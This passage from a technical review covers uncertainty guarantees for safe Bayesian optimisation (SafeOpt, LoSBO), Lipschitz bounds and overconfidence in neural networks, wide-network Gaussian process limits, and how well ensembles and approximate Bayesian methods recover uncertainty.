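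Such a worst-case sum becomes pessimistic with many measurements, because it assumes all the errors push in the same direction. Teutsch and colleagues therefore also prove probabilistic versions for several kinds of noise, including noise with heavier tails than a bell curve and noise for which the engineer knows only a limit on the variance. In the last case, for a fixed grid of inputs, making δ a hundred times smaller multiplies the noise term by ten. For sub-Gaussian noise on a grid of 100 points, the same change increases the term by only about a quarter.

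Jagdt and colleagues address approximate Gaussian processes, for which they know of no earlier uniform bound. They replace the kernel with a finite set of waves at fixed frequencies. For a given number of waves, computing time then grows in proportion to the number of measurements rather than its cube. Their band includes an extra margin for the waves left out. Both 2026 papers still assume that the engineer knows the kernel and a valid B. Vignola, Lee and colleagues (2026) assume the same in *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* and call their assumptions standard in the field.

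### SafeOpt: exploring without an unsafe step

An engineer tuning a robot's controller wants the setting that performs best, but one that performs too badly may crash the robot. *Bayesian optimisation* fits a model, usually a Gaussian process, to the results so far and uses it to choose the next setting to try. SafeOpt, which Sui and colleagues introduced in 2015, also requires every setting tried to score at least some threshold h.

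The engineer supplies a few settings known to be safe and a Lipschitz constant L, which limits how fast the score can change. Each round then has three steps:

1. Compute the band μ ± βs, which gives a lower and an upper limit for the score at every setting.
2. Enlarge the safe set. A new setting counts as safe if the lower limit at some setting already in the set, minus L times the distance between the two, is at least h.
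3. Choose the next trial from the safe settings that could turn out to be the best, or that could make further settings safe. Among these, take the one with the widest band.

If the band contains the true function throughout, every trial is safe, so the probability of even one unsafe trial is at most δ.

A valid β slows progress. In the two-point example with L = 2 and h = 0, the lower limit of 0.45 at x = 0 certifies settings up to 0.23 away. A β of 2 would raise the lower limit to 0.79 and the distance to 0.40. The safety proof requires a valid bound, but Fiedler and colleagues report that, to the best of their knowledge, every earlier implementation of SafeOpt and its variants used a heuristic instead, commonly a constant β of 2, 3 or 4.

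### What happens when β is too small

To test whether this matters in practice, Fiedler and colleagues generated 100 random functions with an RKHS norm of 10. For each function, they drew 10,000 data sets of 100 noisy measurements and gave the Gaussian process the correct kernel and length scale. With β = 2, the true function left the band somewhere in an average of 2,727 of the 10,000 data sets. The standard deviation was 3,882, so the failure rate must have varied widely between functions.

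This was a difficult test for the heuristic because the measurements lay between 0 and 1 but the check covered inputs from −2 to 2, so three quarters of the range contained no data. With an amplitude of 1, the band far from the data ends at ±2, while a function of norm 10 can reach values up to 10. Some of the failures therefore probably come from extrapolation.

SafeOpt measures only inside its safe set, so its own runs are better evidence. Fiedler and colleagues ran each version 10,000 times on each of 100 functions with true norm 10, using a Lipschitz constant calculated from each function. They set δ to 0.01 wherever they used the valid formula for β. The last column gives performance on a scale from 0 percent at the safety threshold to 100 percent at the function's maximum.

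| How β was set | Runs with a violation | Same, worst function | Runs that never started | Final performance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant, β = 2 | 3.95% | 28.62% | 1.93% | 88.75% |
| Valid formula, B = 2.5 (too low) | 0.859% | 13.38% | 3.16% | 88.76% |
| Valid formula, B = 10 (correct) | 0 | 0 | 30.40% | 82.45% |
| Valid formula, B = 20 (too high) | 0 | 0 | 68.34% | 76.69% |

The paper's text describes one function on which 2,862 of 10,000 runs broke the safety limit with β = 2. This matches the rate for the worst of the 100 functions, and the average rate is about a seventh of it. The worst case is the relevant one because the frequentist guarantee has to hold for each function separately. In the second row, where the norm bound is four times too low, fewer than 1 percent of all runs broke the limit, which looks acceptable for δ = 0.01, but more than 13 percent did on the worst function.

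When the norm bound was correct or too large, none of the million runs in each row had a violation. But with these bounds, SafeOpt often couldn't find anything new that it was allowed to try. This happened in 30 percent of runs with the exact norm, which an engineer wouldn't know, and in 68 percent with twice the norm.

### Where would the norm bound come from?

Fiedler and colleagues argue that nobody can currently derive a numerical norm bound B from realistic engineering knowledge in non-trivial cases. They review the known ways of writing the norm. For kernels that depend only on the difference between inputs, the norm is a kind of energy that penalises high frequencies. This makes the norm easier to understand, but an engineer who knows that a score changes by at most 2 per unit still can't calculate B from that.

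Jagdt and colleagues write a function as a sum of waves with coefficients α₁, α₂, …, and its squared norm as α₁²/λ₁ + α₂²/λ₂ + …, where λᵢ is the variance that the prior gives to αᵢ. Under this formula, a tiny change in the function can greatly change its norm. If the true function contains a wave with a λ of 10⁻¹² and a coefficient of only 0.001, that wave adds 10⁻⁶/10⁻¹², or one million, to the squared norm. A wave too small for most sensors to detect can therefore raise the norm from 1.5 to about 1,000. A band computed with B = 1.5 might still contain the function, because the wave barely changes it, but the proof would no longer apply, because the norm would exceed B.

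Measurements don't solve the problem either, because even exact function values give only a lower limit on the norm. The smoothest function through 1 at x = 0 and 0.5 at x = 2 has a norm of 1.07. If a third measurement gives −1 at x = 1, the smallest possible norm rises to 3.2, so B = 1.5 was too small from the start. An engineer could choose a very large B, but the table shows how much this widens the error bars, and without a way to estimate the norm it's unclear what "very large" means. The engineer can't try several values when the first failure may destroy the robot. Fiedler, Menn and Trimpe (2024), *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control*, conclude that SafeOpt-type algorithms can't currently be shown to be safe in practice while they depend on B.

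The norm can also be estimated with a statistical guarantee. In *PACSBO*, Tokmak, Schön and Baumann (2024) generate random functions that fit the measurements and calculate the functions' norms. Their guarantee assumes that the average norm, over infinitely many such functions, is at least the true norm. In *Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces*, Tokmak, Krishnan and colleagues (2025) rank the norms instead of averaging them. They generate 1,000 random functions, discard some of those with the largest norms (up to almost 80 with their settings), and use the largest remaining norm as B. A neural network can raise this estimate, but the proof doesn't rely on the network.

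In a test on 200 artificial functions, the estimate fell below the true norm twice. On a real pendulum, the resulting algorithm improved a controller over 30 trials, all of them safe. The guarantee is weaker than these results suggest, because the settings allow a 10 percent chance that B is too low and a 1 percent chance that the band fails for other reasons. That leaves a guaranteed safety probability of 89 percent, which holds with 99 percent confidence.

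The guarantee also assumes that the true function's norm and the norms of the random functions are independent draws from the same distribution. Tokmak and colleagues acknowledge that this puts a prior on the true function, which essentially returns them to the Bayesian setting. The 200 test functions were random sums of kernel bumps, much like the functions used to produce the estimate, so the test provides little evidence about physical systems that behave differently. Still, the method replaces a fixed guess with one that depends on the data.

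### When the kernel itself is wrong

Even a careful choice of B fails if the kernel is wrong, because the norm is defined relative to the kernel. For example, the bell-shaped function exp(−x²/2) has norm 1 under a squared-exponential kernel with length scale 1, but its norm rises to 1.9 if the length scale is 1.4. At length scales of √2 (about 1.414) or more, the norm is infinite, so no value of B is valid.

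Fitting the kernel to the data can easily cross such a threshold. In the two-point example, maximising the marginal likelihood moved the length scale from 1 to about 4. If an engineer refits the kernel but keeps B at 1.5, the half-width at x = 1 falls from 3.2 to 0.44. The output does not show that the formula's central assumption may have failed.

Fiedler and colleagues tested SafeOpt using Matérn kernels with a length scale four times too long. They report safety violations in 12.57 percent of all runs, and in 943 of 10,000 runs (9.43 percent) on the worst function. These figures can't both be right, since the worst function's rate can't be below the average, but either is far above the allowed 1 percent. When they used a squared-exponential kernel with the correct length scale on functions from a rougher Matérn kernel, they saw essentially no change in exploration performance. They suspect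 the length scale matters more than the kernel family.

A partial defence is to use the shortest plausible length scale. *Sharp Calibrated Gaussian Processes* (Capone, Hirche and Pleiss, 2023) cites a 2022 result by Capone and colleagues that, for common kernels, shortening the length scale raises the posterior variance, apart from a factor that depends on the ratio of the old and new length scales. If length scales from 1 to 4 are plausible in the two-point example, the engineer would use the standard deviation of 0.60 rather than 0.085. This still requires the right kernel family and a range that includes the true length scale.

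The 2023 paper aims for calibration rather than coverage at every input. Capone and colleagues fit one Gaussian process for the mean, then use held-out data to choose a second set of kernel parameters for the error bars. They pick the narrowest intervals that contain the required share of the held-out outcomes, which is related to conformal prediction. In one illustration, the ordinary 95 percent interval contains less than 80 percent of the data, even though it is needlessly wide far from the measurements. Recalibration can correct the average coverage without a norm bound, but it assumes that future cases come from the same distribution as the held-out ones and allows errors to concentrate in one region. SafeOpt couldn't rely on recalibration because it deliberately moves to settings unlike those it has tried.

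### Safety from a slope limit alone

Fiedler and colleagues' solution, Lipschitz-only Safe Bayesian Optimization (LoSBO), removes the Gaussian process from the safety argument. It determines which settings are safe from the measurements, a Lipschitz constant L and a limit E on the size of the noise. Suppose L is 2, E is 0.1, the safety threshold is 0, and a trial gives a measurement of 1. The true score at that setting is at least 0.9 and can fall by at most 2 per unit of distance, so the score is at or above the threshold at every setting within 0.9/2 = 0.45. Valid SafeOpt certified settings within 0.23 of the same setting. If L and E are correct, LoSBO's guarantee is certain rather than probable.

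The Gaussian process still chooses which safe setting to try next, so a bad kernel or a small β can waste trials but can't cause an unsafe one. In the experiments, LoSBO had no violations, failed to start in 0.018 percent of runs and reached a final performance of 90.90 percent, better than any version of SafeOpt. There is no proof that LoSBO will find the best reachable setting, and Fiedler and colleagues suspect that it could get stuck in unusual cases, though they never saw this happen. They also set E to twice the true noise limit in these runs, because otherwise a safe setting close to the threshold could give a reading below it and trigger a false alarm.

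Tokmak and colleagues object that the noise limit and the Lipschitz constant L are usually unknown too, and that estimating L is about as hard as estimating the norm. The experiments don't address this objection, because they use a value of L calculated from the true function and increased by 10 percent. Fiedler and colleagues agree that L can't come from trials, since those trials would already have to be safe. They argue that an engineer can sometimes get it from physics or a detailed simulation, and can at least understand what the number means.

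LoSBO's assumed limit on slope is easier to justify than a norm bound. For a squared-exponential kernel with amplitude 1 and length scale 1, any function with a norm of at most 1.5 also has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1.5, but a function that meets the slope limit may not meet the norm bound. However, LoSBO needs a stricter assumption about noise, that its magnitude never exceeds a bound E. Gaussian noise has no upper limit, so if its standard deviation is 0.1 and the engineer sets E to 0.3, about one measurement in 370 will break the assumption.

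The proof uses no property of the Gaussian process, so a neural network could choose the trials and the guarantee would be the same. With these numbers, a measurement of 1 certifies only settings up to 0.45 away, whichever model makes the predictions.

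## Why do ordinary neural networks lack both guarantees?

LoSBO needs a limit on how fast the true function can change, while a certificate for the model needs a limit, M, on how fast the model's predictions can change. For a Gaussian process, a few multiplications give a usable M. A similar calculation for neural networks often gives an M too large to be useful.

### Multiplying the layers

Each layer of a feed-forward network multiplies the numbers it receives by a matrix of weights, adds a constant to each result, and applies an *activation function*. A common activation function is ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. The last layer usually has no activation function.

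The *spectral norm* of a matrix W, written ‖W‖, is the largest factor by which the matrix can stretch a list of numbers. In symbols, it is the largest value of |Wv|/|v| over all lists v, where |v| is the length of v. The added constants cancel in the difference between two outputs, and ReLU never moves two numbers further apart. Two inputs a distance d apart are therefore at most ‖W₁‖d apart after the first layer and ‖W₂‖‖W₁‖d apart after the second. After all K layers:

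M ≤ ‖W₁‖ × ‖W₂‖ × … × ‖W_K‖

An ordinary ReLU network always has a finite Lipschitz constant, but the product of the layers' norms, which bounds it, can be large. If ten layers each have a norm of 2, the bound is 2¹⁰, or 1,024.

Self-attention, the central operation in transformers, the design behind most language models, is an exception. It replaces each item in a sequence with a weighted average of all the items. The weights depend on products of the items, so the output changes faster when the items are large. In the simplest version, each item is a single number and every weight matrix equals 1. For the sequence a, s, −s, the first output changes by (1 + 2s²)/3 per unit of a near a = 0, which is 67 for s = 10 and 6,667 for s = 100. *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan, 2026) explains that no single constant bounds this rate of change for all inputs. The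 bounds it reviews for inputs of limited size grow with sequence length.

### Why the product is too large

The product of the layer norms equals the true constant only if every layer stretches the same direction as the layer before it. Suppose a layer with two inputs doubles the first number and halves the second, and the next layer does the opposite. Each has a norm of 2. Ten such layers in alternation return any pair of positive numbers unchanged, so the true constant is 1, but the product is 1,024. If all ten layers doubled the same number, the product would still be 1,024, but the true constant would be 1,024 too.

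In *Lipschitz regularity of deep neural networks*, Scaman and Virmaux (2018) measured the gap on data from a Gaussian process with a smooth kernel. They trained networks with 20 neurons per layer on 15,000 points with two input variables. With so few variables, they could search a fine grid for the steepest slope.

| Layers | Product of the norms | Steepest slope on the grid |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 33 | 6.6 |
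| 5 | 134 | 7.1 |
| 7 | 295 | 6.5 |
| 10 | 19,248 | 17.1 |

Suppose the ten-layer network's output must change by 1 to alter a decision. The product guarantees that the decision stays the same for input changes up to 0.00005, while the grid search suggests a limit of about 0.058. The grid search can't guarantee that limit because it could miss a steeper piece between grid points, and the search becomes impossible with many input variables.

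Scaman and Virmaux reduced the ten-layer bound to 2,463 with a more careful calculation that treats neighbouring layers in pairs. The same approach reduced the bound for AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, from 36 million to about 5 million. They did not determine whether the true constants were close to these bounds or far below them.

Part of the excess in the bound can come from the activation functions. Scaman and Virmaux list the sigmoid, an S-shaped activation function, with a Lipschitz constant of 1, but Luo and colleagues prove that the exact value is ¼. In a network with nine sigmoid layers, this correction divides the bound by 4⁹, or 262,144. It doesn't change the bound for ReLU networks, because ReLU's constant is 1.

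### Why not compute the constant exactly?

At any input, each ReLU neuron is either on or off. While this pattern stays the same, the network is a linear function whose slope is easy to calculate. The exact Lipschitz constant is the steepest slope among all patterns that some input can produce. With 300 neurons there are 2³⁰⁰ conceivable patterns, far too many to check one by one.

Scaman and Virmaux proved that finding the exact Lipschitz constant is NP-hard even for networks with two layers. An algorithm that was fast on every such network would therefore also solve a large class of problems for which nobody has found a fast method. Jordan and Dimakis (2020), in *Exactly Computing the Local Lipschitz Constant of ReLU Networks*, showed that, under standard assumptions about computing, no efficient deterministic algorithm can guarantee even a tight estimate.

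Limiting a model to a few inputs, such as water depth and runway slope, does not generally make the problem easy. A network with one hidden layer of n neurons and d inputs has on the order of nᵈ linear pieces. With 100 neurons, that is about 10,000 pieces for two inputs, which a computer can check, but 10²⁰ for ten inputs. Froese, Grillo and colleagues (2025) prove in *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* that, under a widely believed conjecture, no general method does much better than going through the pieces.

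These results concern the hardest networks, so a particular trained network may be easier. Engineers can also choose a design that makes the calculation easy. For example, Froese and colleagues give a fast algorithm for computing one version of the constant in networks whose output is a convex function of the input. Other designs limit the slope of every layer. The difficulty applies when someone has trained a network for accuracy and then wants to certify it.

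### What training does to the slope

Ordinary training ignores how steeply a network's output changes between examples, so the network's Lipschitz constant is whatever training happens to produce. Luo and colleagues say that how this constant changes during training is an open problem.

In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2014) found *adversarial examples*, which are images with changes too small for a person to notice that make a network give the wrong answer. To see how such small changes could grow, they calculated the norm of each layer. The product of these norms is an upper bound on how much the network can amplify a change, so a small product would prove that no adversarial examples exist within some distance of an image. A large product doesn't prove that any exist, because the true maximum amplification may be much smaller.

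Fitting noisy data too closely can give any model a steep slope. In the Gaussian process example, two measurements 0.1 apart had values of 1 and −1. A network that reproduces both exactly must have a slope of at least 20 somewhere between them. The Gaussian process had an average slope of 6.6 there because it treated most of the difference as noise.

Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, prove a general version of this. If a model with p parameters fits n examples with d input variables more closely than the noise level, then with high probability its Lipschitz constant is at least on the order of √(nd/p), ignoring logarithmic factors and a factor that depends on how far below the noise level the fit goes. For a million examples with 1,000 variables each, a model with a million parameters has a constant on the order of 30 or more. Reducing this lower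 limit to order 1 takes a billion parameters.

The theorem requires that the labels contain real noise and that the inputs be spread out like points on a high-dimensional sphere, where any function with a limited slope is nearly constant over most of the space. The parameters must also be of moderate size, and small changes to them must change the output only a little. Even then, a billion parameters just make a smooth fit possible, and training may still produce a steep one. The lower limit does not apply to a model of any size that doesn't fit the noise.

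### Confidence far from the data

A network that predicts landing distance in the usual way returns a single number, with no predictive distribution at all. A classifier does return probabilities. Its last layer gives each class a score, and the *softmax* function converts the scores z₁, z₂, … into positive numbers that add up to 1:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / (exp(z₁) + exp(z₂) + …)

A classifier's confidence is the largest of its output probabilities. Unlike the formula for a Gaussian process's variance, the formula for these probabilities has no term that measures how close the input is to the training data.

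Suppose an input moves away from the data in a straight line, and the scores of two classes at distance t are 2t and t. The classifier's confidence in the first class is then 1/(1 + exp(−t)), which rises as the input gets farther from the data, from 0.73 at t = 1 to 0.993 at t = 5 and 0.99995 at t = 10.

*Why ReLU Networks Yield High-Confidence Predictions Far Away From the Training Data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2019) proves that ReLU classifiers typically become highly confident far from their training data. A ReLU network has finitely many linear pieces, so an input moving in one direction eventually enters a piece that it never leaves. Within that piece, each class score changes linearly with distance. Unless the leading scores rise at exactly the same rate, the gap between them grows without limit and the confidence tends to 1. The winning class is the one whose score rises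 fastest in that outermost piece, where there may be no data.

Real inputs don't go to infinity, and pixel values have a fixed range. The theorem also doesn't establish how far out confidence becomes misleading. But Hein and colleagues also tested image classifiers within the normal pixel range and found noise images that a conventionally trained network classified with high confidence.

Neither a different activation function nor a smaller Lipschitz constant solves the problem. With an S-shaped function such as the sigmoid, the neurons level off far from the data, so the scores do too. The confidence then settles at a fixed value, perhaps 0.6 or 0.999, that still doesn't depend on whether there were data nearby. With a smaller Lipschitz constant, the scores in the example might rise half as fast, but the confidence would still reach 0.993, at t = 10 instead of t = 5.

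### Calibration on familiar inputs

A network's confidence is easier to check on inputs that resemble the training data, because an engineer can compare it with accuracy on held-out examples. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues made this comparison for then-recent image classifiers in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2017). For a 110-layer network on a standard set of images with 100 classes, confidence and accuracy differed by 16.5 percentage points on average. A much smaller network of a 1998 design was far better calibrated, though less accurate.

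The usual training loss helps explain the result. With two classes, the loss on a correctly classified example is log(1 + exp(−g)), where g is the gap between the two scores. Increasing the gap from 3 to 6 reduces the loss from 0.049 to 0.0025 without changing the answer. Once a large network classifies nearly all its training images correctly, training can keep lowering the loss by raising confidence. Guo and colleagues found that dividing all scores by one fitted number removed most of the calibration error on similar data.

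Overconfidence on familiar data is common but not inevitable. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Minderer, Djolonga and colleagues, 2021) found that some of the newest and most accurate image models were also among the best calibrated. The stage of training can matter as much as the model's design. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) shows that GPT-4 was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions after its initial training, but much less so after the later training that made it a useful assistant.

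In *Humanity's Last Exam*, Phan, Gatti and colleagues (2025) asked language models to answer very difficult questions and state their confidence in each answer. All the models they tested at the time had calibration errors above 70 percent. These errors overstate the problem for ordinary use, because the team had discarded questions that leading models answered correctly. A model that is well calibrated across all questions will look overconfident on questions chosen because it failed them. Still, a user with hard questions is also asking ones the model is more likely to get wrong, so they can't rely on its average calibration.

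Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, point to how developers grade answers. If a correct answer earns one point and both "I don't know" and a wrong answer earn zero, a guess with a 10 percent chance of being right earns 0.1 points on average. Training or selecting models by such scores therefore rewards confident guesses.

### Aren't very wide networks Gaussian processes?

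A serious objection to contrasting the two kinds of model is that large neural networks may inherit the guarantees of Gaussian processes. A network with random weights becomes a Gaussian process as the number of neurons in each layer goes to infinity, so a large network may already be close to one.

Radford Neal showed in 1996 that a neural network with one hidden layer can approach a Gaussian process as the layer widens. The network's output is a sum of contributions from many neurons. If the weights are random and independent, and their size shrinks suitably as the layer widens, the central limit theorem applies, so the outputs at any finite set of inputs approach a joint Gaussian distribution, as in a Gaussian process.

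Lee, Bahri and colleagues (2018), in *Deep Neural Networks as Gaussian Processes*, extended the result to deep networks, as did another group at the same time. The kernel follows from a calculation that repeats at every layer. For D input variables and no added constants, it starts from K₀(x, x′) = x·x′/D, the dot product of the inputs divided by D. Each hidden layer with activation function φ then gives

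Kₗ₊₁(x, x′) = v × E[φ(u)φ(u′)]

Here u and u′ are jointly Gaussian with variances and covariance taken from Kₗ, E is the average over them, and v sets the size of the weights. With ReLU and v = 2, the variance stays the same from layer to layer. For two inputs at right angles, the correlation between the outputs is 0.32 after one hidden layer, 0.49 after two and 0.87 after ten. A deeper network of this kind therefore has a prior under which the outputs for different inputs are more alike.

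This kernel can also give badly misleading error bars. A ReLU network without added constants satisfies f(10x) = 10f(x), whatever its weights. A noise-free measurement at x therefore fixes the output at 10x and 1,000x, and the matching Gaussian process has a standard deviation of exactly zero there. Added constants weaken this effect, but a Gaussian process's uncertainty far from the data still depends on its kernel, so a kernel derived from a network needs as much justification as any other.

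### What happens after training

Neal's result describes networks before training. In 2018, Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler introduced the *neural tangent kernel* to extend the theory to training. The gradient of the output at an input x lists how much that output would change per unit change in each weight. The tangent kernel T(x, x′) is the dot product of the gradients at x and x′, so it determines how much a training step that corrects the output at x′ also changes the output at x.

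In the limit of infinite width, each weight moves so little during training that T stays fixed. Training to zero squared error then has a simple result. With one training input x₁ and measured output y, a network that starts as the random function F₀ ends as

f(x) = F₀(x) + r(y − F₀(x₁)), where r = T(x, x₁)/T(x₁, x₁)

If we train many networks from different random starts, their average prediction at x is ry, which is also the posterior mean of a Gaussian process with kernel T. Their spread comes from F₀(x) − rF₀(x₁). The random starting functions F₀ follow the layer kernel K, the final Kₗ from the recursion above, while r comes from T. A Bayesian posterior would use the same kernel for both.

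The numbers are easy to work out for a ReLU network with one hidden layer, a starting variance of 1, a noise-free measurement of 1, and a test input at 60 degrees to the training input:

| Method | Mean | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Ensemble of trained wide networks | 0.47 | 0.81 |
| Gaussian process with layer kernel K | 0.61 | 0.79 |
| Gaussian process with tangent kernel T | 0.47 | 1.25 |

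The ensemble has the mean of one Gaussian process and nearly the standard deviation of the other. The tangent kernel starts with a variance of 2 here, but halving it to match the networks still leaves the last standard deviation at 0.88. If training changes only the final layer, T equals K and the ensemble does match a posterior. He, Lakshminarayanan and Teh (2020), in *Bayesian Deep Ensembles via the Neural Tangent Kernel*, correct the mismatch under full training by adding a fixed random function to each network, so that the starting functions also follow T. They prove that the resulting error bars are never narrower than those of the ordinary ensemble.

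The theory also leaves out feature learning, which practical networks depend on. If the kernel doesn't change during training, the network can't learn from the data which features of an image matter. In *On Exact Computation with an Infinitely Wide Neural Net*, Arora, Du and colleagues (2019) used the exact tangent kernel of a convolutional network to classify images in the standard CIFAR-10 collection, and 77 percent were classified correctly. Comparable finite networks did about 6 percentage points better, even without some common training aids. Researchers can scale the weights differently so that features still change at infinite width, but training is then no longer regression with a fixed kernel.

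### How close is a finite network to the limit?

Real networks have finite width, so an assurance case that relies on this theory needs a bound on the difference. Most recent bounds use the *Wasserstein distance*. The 2-Wasserstein distance between two probability distributions is the smallest root-mean-square distance that probability has to move to turn one into the other. If it is below 0.1, the two means of a single output differ by at most 0.1, and so do the two standard deviations.

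Mosig García, Agazzi and Trevisan (2025) prove in *Quantitative convergence of trained single layer neural networks to Gaussian processes* that, for trained networks with one hidden layer, the squared distance to the corresponding Gaussian process shrinks at least as fast as log(n)/n, where n is the number of hidden neurons. Going from 1,000 neurons to 100,000 makes the bound on the distance itself about eight times smaller. The proof requires a smooth, bounded activation function, which excludes ReLU.

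The theorem also requires a minimum width that depends on the training data. For 1,000 training points with input and output values of typical size 1, and the S-shaped activation function tanh, the condition fails below about a trillion hidden neurons, even with the most favourable kernel matrix. With ten training points, it still requires more than two million. Much narrower networks may well behave like the limit, but this theorem doesn't prove that they do.

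Adams, Patanè and colleagues (2024), in *Finite Neural Networks as Mixtures of Gaussian Processes*, take a different approach that covers finite networks of any depth. They start from a network whose weights have a probability distribution, either before training or as the result of approximate Bayesian training. Their algorithm then works through the layers:

1. Calculate the distribution of the layer's values before the activation function, which is a Gaussian or a mixture of Gaussians.
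2. Replace it with a finite set of points, each with a probability, and bound the error.
3. Pass the points through the activation function and the next layer of random weights, which gives a new mixture.

The algorithm can also merge similar components to keep the mixture small. The final bound is the sum of the errors from all layers, each multiplied by the Lipschitz constants of the later layers. It therefore also involves a product of layer norms, with similar consequences. In the following results, Adams and colleagues divide the distance by the root-mean-square size of the outputs, so a bound above 1 allows an error larger than a typical output.

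| Data and network | Estimated distance | Proven bound |
|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits, one hidden layer | 0.0006 | 0.053 |
| Handwritten digits, two hidden layers | 0.0013 | 0.45 |
| CIFAR-10, convolutional layers plus two hidden layers | 0.049 | 2.4 |
| CIFAR-10, randomly switched-off neurons in the convolutional layers | 0.27 | 180 |

The estimates, which come from random samples, suggest that the mixtures are good approximations in the first three cases. The proven bounds are useful only for the shallow networks. Adams and colleagues prove that larger mixtures can make the bound arbitrarily small, but the number of points can grow exponentially with the number of neurons in a layer. In one test on noisy sine curves, a network with two hidden layers had a bound of about 2.5 even with ten times as many points and no merging.

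Even a tight bound would only show that a network's predicted uncertainty is close to that of a known mixture. If approximate Bayesian training makes the network's error bars too narrow, the mixture's error bars will be too narrow as well.

Both of these guarantees also apply to a finite list of inputs, whereas a uniform error bound has to cover every input. *Lifting Finite-Sample Gaussian Approximation of Wide Neural Networks to Functional Convergence* (2026) addresses this limitation for networks with random weights. It starts from a bound that holds at every width but contains a constant that depends on the chosen inputs. That constant could grow as more inputs are added to fill the gaps, so the paper introduces a condition that limits its growth. It verifies the condition for polynomial activation functions on grids of inputs, but not for ReLU, sigmoid or tanh.

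## How much uncertainty do ensembles and Bayesian networks recover?

Ordinary training produces one set of weights, although many other sets would fit the same data about as well. Networks with those other weights make similar predictions at the training inputs but may differ elsewhere, so the spread of their predictions is a natural estimate of epistemic uncertainty. The estimate depends on which networks a method includes.

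### From one network to many

A *Bayesian neural network* starts from a prior distribution over the weights, usually an independent bell curve around zero for each. Bayes' rule multiplies the prior density of each set of weights by the probability that those weights give to the training data. After rescaling, this gives the posterior, and the predictive distribution is an average over it:

p(y | x, data) = average of p(y | x, w) over weights w drawn from the posterior

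Nobody can calculate this average exactly for a network of useful size. The most faithful approximation is *Hamiltonian Monte Carlo* (HMC), which simulates a particle moving through the space of weights and records its position at intervals. In the long run, these positions are samples from the exact posterior. In *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?* (2021), Izmailov, Vikram and colleagues ran HMC on 512 specialised processors, and a single sample could take tens of thousands of passes through the training data. They intended the result as a reference for judging methods that need less computation.

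*Mean-field variational inference* approximates the posterior with a separate Gaussian for each weight. Training adjusts the mean and width of each Gaussian to balance fitting the data against staying close to the prior. The method doubles the number of parameters, as Gillis and Trappenberg point out, and ignores all correlations between weights.

Dropout is a training technique that switches off a random share of the neurons at each step. *Monte Carlo dropout* also switches neurons off at prediction time. The engineer runs the same input through the network perhaps 100 times and uses the spread of the outputs as the uncertainty estimate. Training takes no extra computation, but the spread depends on the dropout rate. Suppose an output is the sum of 100 neurons that contribute 1 each, and dropout removes each with probability 0.1. The standard deviation of the output is then 3, regardless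 of how many examples were used to train the weights.

The *Laplace approximation* fits a Gaussian around the weights of a trained network. The more sharply the loss curves around those weights, the narrower the Gaussian. For a single weight, a second derivative of 100 gives a standard deviation of 1/√100, or 0.1. For a million weights, the matrix of second derivatives has a trillion entries, so engineers simplify it or apply the method only to the last layer. The approximation describes only the region around one solution.

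A *deep ensemble* is a set of several networks, often five or ten, that have the same design and are trained on the same data, but with different random starting weights and a different order of examples. Its prediction is the average of the networks' predictions. Training takes five or ten times as much computation as training a single network, and the method has no explicit prior.

### The gap between two clusters

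In the two-point Gaussian process example, the standard deviation was 0.10 at both measurements and 0.60 halfway between them. Foong, Burt and colleagues (2019) proved in *On the Expressiveness of Approximate Inference in Bayesian Neural Networks* that two of the methods that take little computation can't reproduce this pattern in a ReLU network with one hidden layer. With the same 0.10 at both measurements, the standard deviation halfway between them can't exceed 0.10 with dropout in the hidden layer, or 0.14 with mean-field inference and inputs shifted so that the midpoint is zero.

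The proof for dropout is short. The output is a weighted sum of the hidden neurons' values h₁(x), h₂(x), …, and dropout makes the weights w₁, w₂, … vary independently. The variance of the output is therefore

Var(w₁)h₁(x)² + Var(w₂)h₂(x)² + … + a constant

Along any line through the inputs, each squared term is zero while its neuron is off and curves upward once the neuron is on. Between any two points, a sum of such curves can't rise above the straight line joining its values at those points. A better optimiser or a different prior wouldn't change this, because the restriction comes from the weights varying independently.

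To check that the problem came from the approximation and not the network, Foong and colleagues fitted a network with 50 hidden neurons to two clusters of points. HMC and the matching infinite-width Gaussian process gave almost identical error bars, which were much wider between the clusters than at them. Mean-field inference and dropout gave error bars that were as narrow between the clusters as at them.

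The theorem doesn't apply to networks with two or more hidden layers. Foong and colleagues proved that both methods can represent any continuous mean and variance at that depth, but training didn't find good solutions. In the gap between the clusters, the Gaussian process's standard deviation was often about ten times that of the approximations, and extra layers didn't help. Even when the initial weights gave suitably wide error bars in the gap, training removed them, so the training objective is at least partly responsible. Later work was more favourable to depth. In *Understanding Approximation for Bayesian Inference in Neural Networks* (2022), a mean-field network with three hidden layers of 100 neurons showed significant uncertainty in the gap, though less than HMC.

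Missing uncertainty matters when engineers use uncertainty estimates to decide what to measure next. Foong and colleagues tested this on ship propulsion data with 14 input variables. Each method started with five random examples, then added 50 more one at a time, always picking the example with the highest predicted variance. The table gives the final test error, on a scale where always predicting the average scores about 1.

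| Method | One hidden layer: chosen / random examples | Four hidden layers: chosen / random examples |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian process | 0.04 / 0.12 | 0.05 / 0.16 |
| Mean-field inference | 0.94 / 0.15 | 0.31 / 0.32 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.69 / 0.22 | 0.45 / 0.47 |

With one hidden layer, choosing examples by predicted variance reduced the Gaussian process's error to a third of what random selection gave, but with mean-field inference or dropout it did far worse than random selection. Mean-field inference never selected examples from many of the clusters, including all those nearest the centre of the data. Dropout kept selecting from clusters it had already sampled heavily, because its uncertainty there didn't fall. Foong and colleagues picked this data set after seeing the approximate methods fail on it, so the results show how bad the failure can be, but not how common it is.

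### A ceiling on confidence far away

An ordinary ReLU classifier typically becomes certain as an input moves away from the data. Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig (2020), in *Being Bayesian, Even Just a Bit, Fixes Overconfidence in ReLU Networks*, showed that uncertainty about the last layer's weights alone is enough to prevent this for two classes. Let g be the gap between the two class scores and v its variance under the bell curve over the weights. The confidence is then approximately

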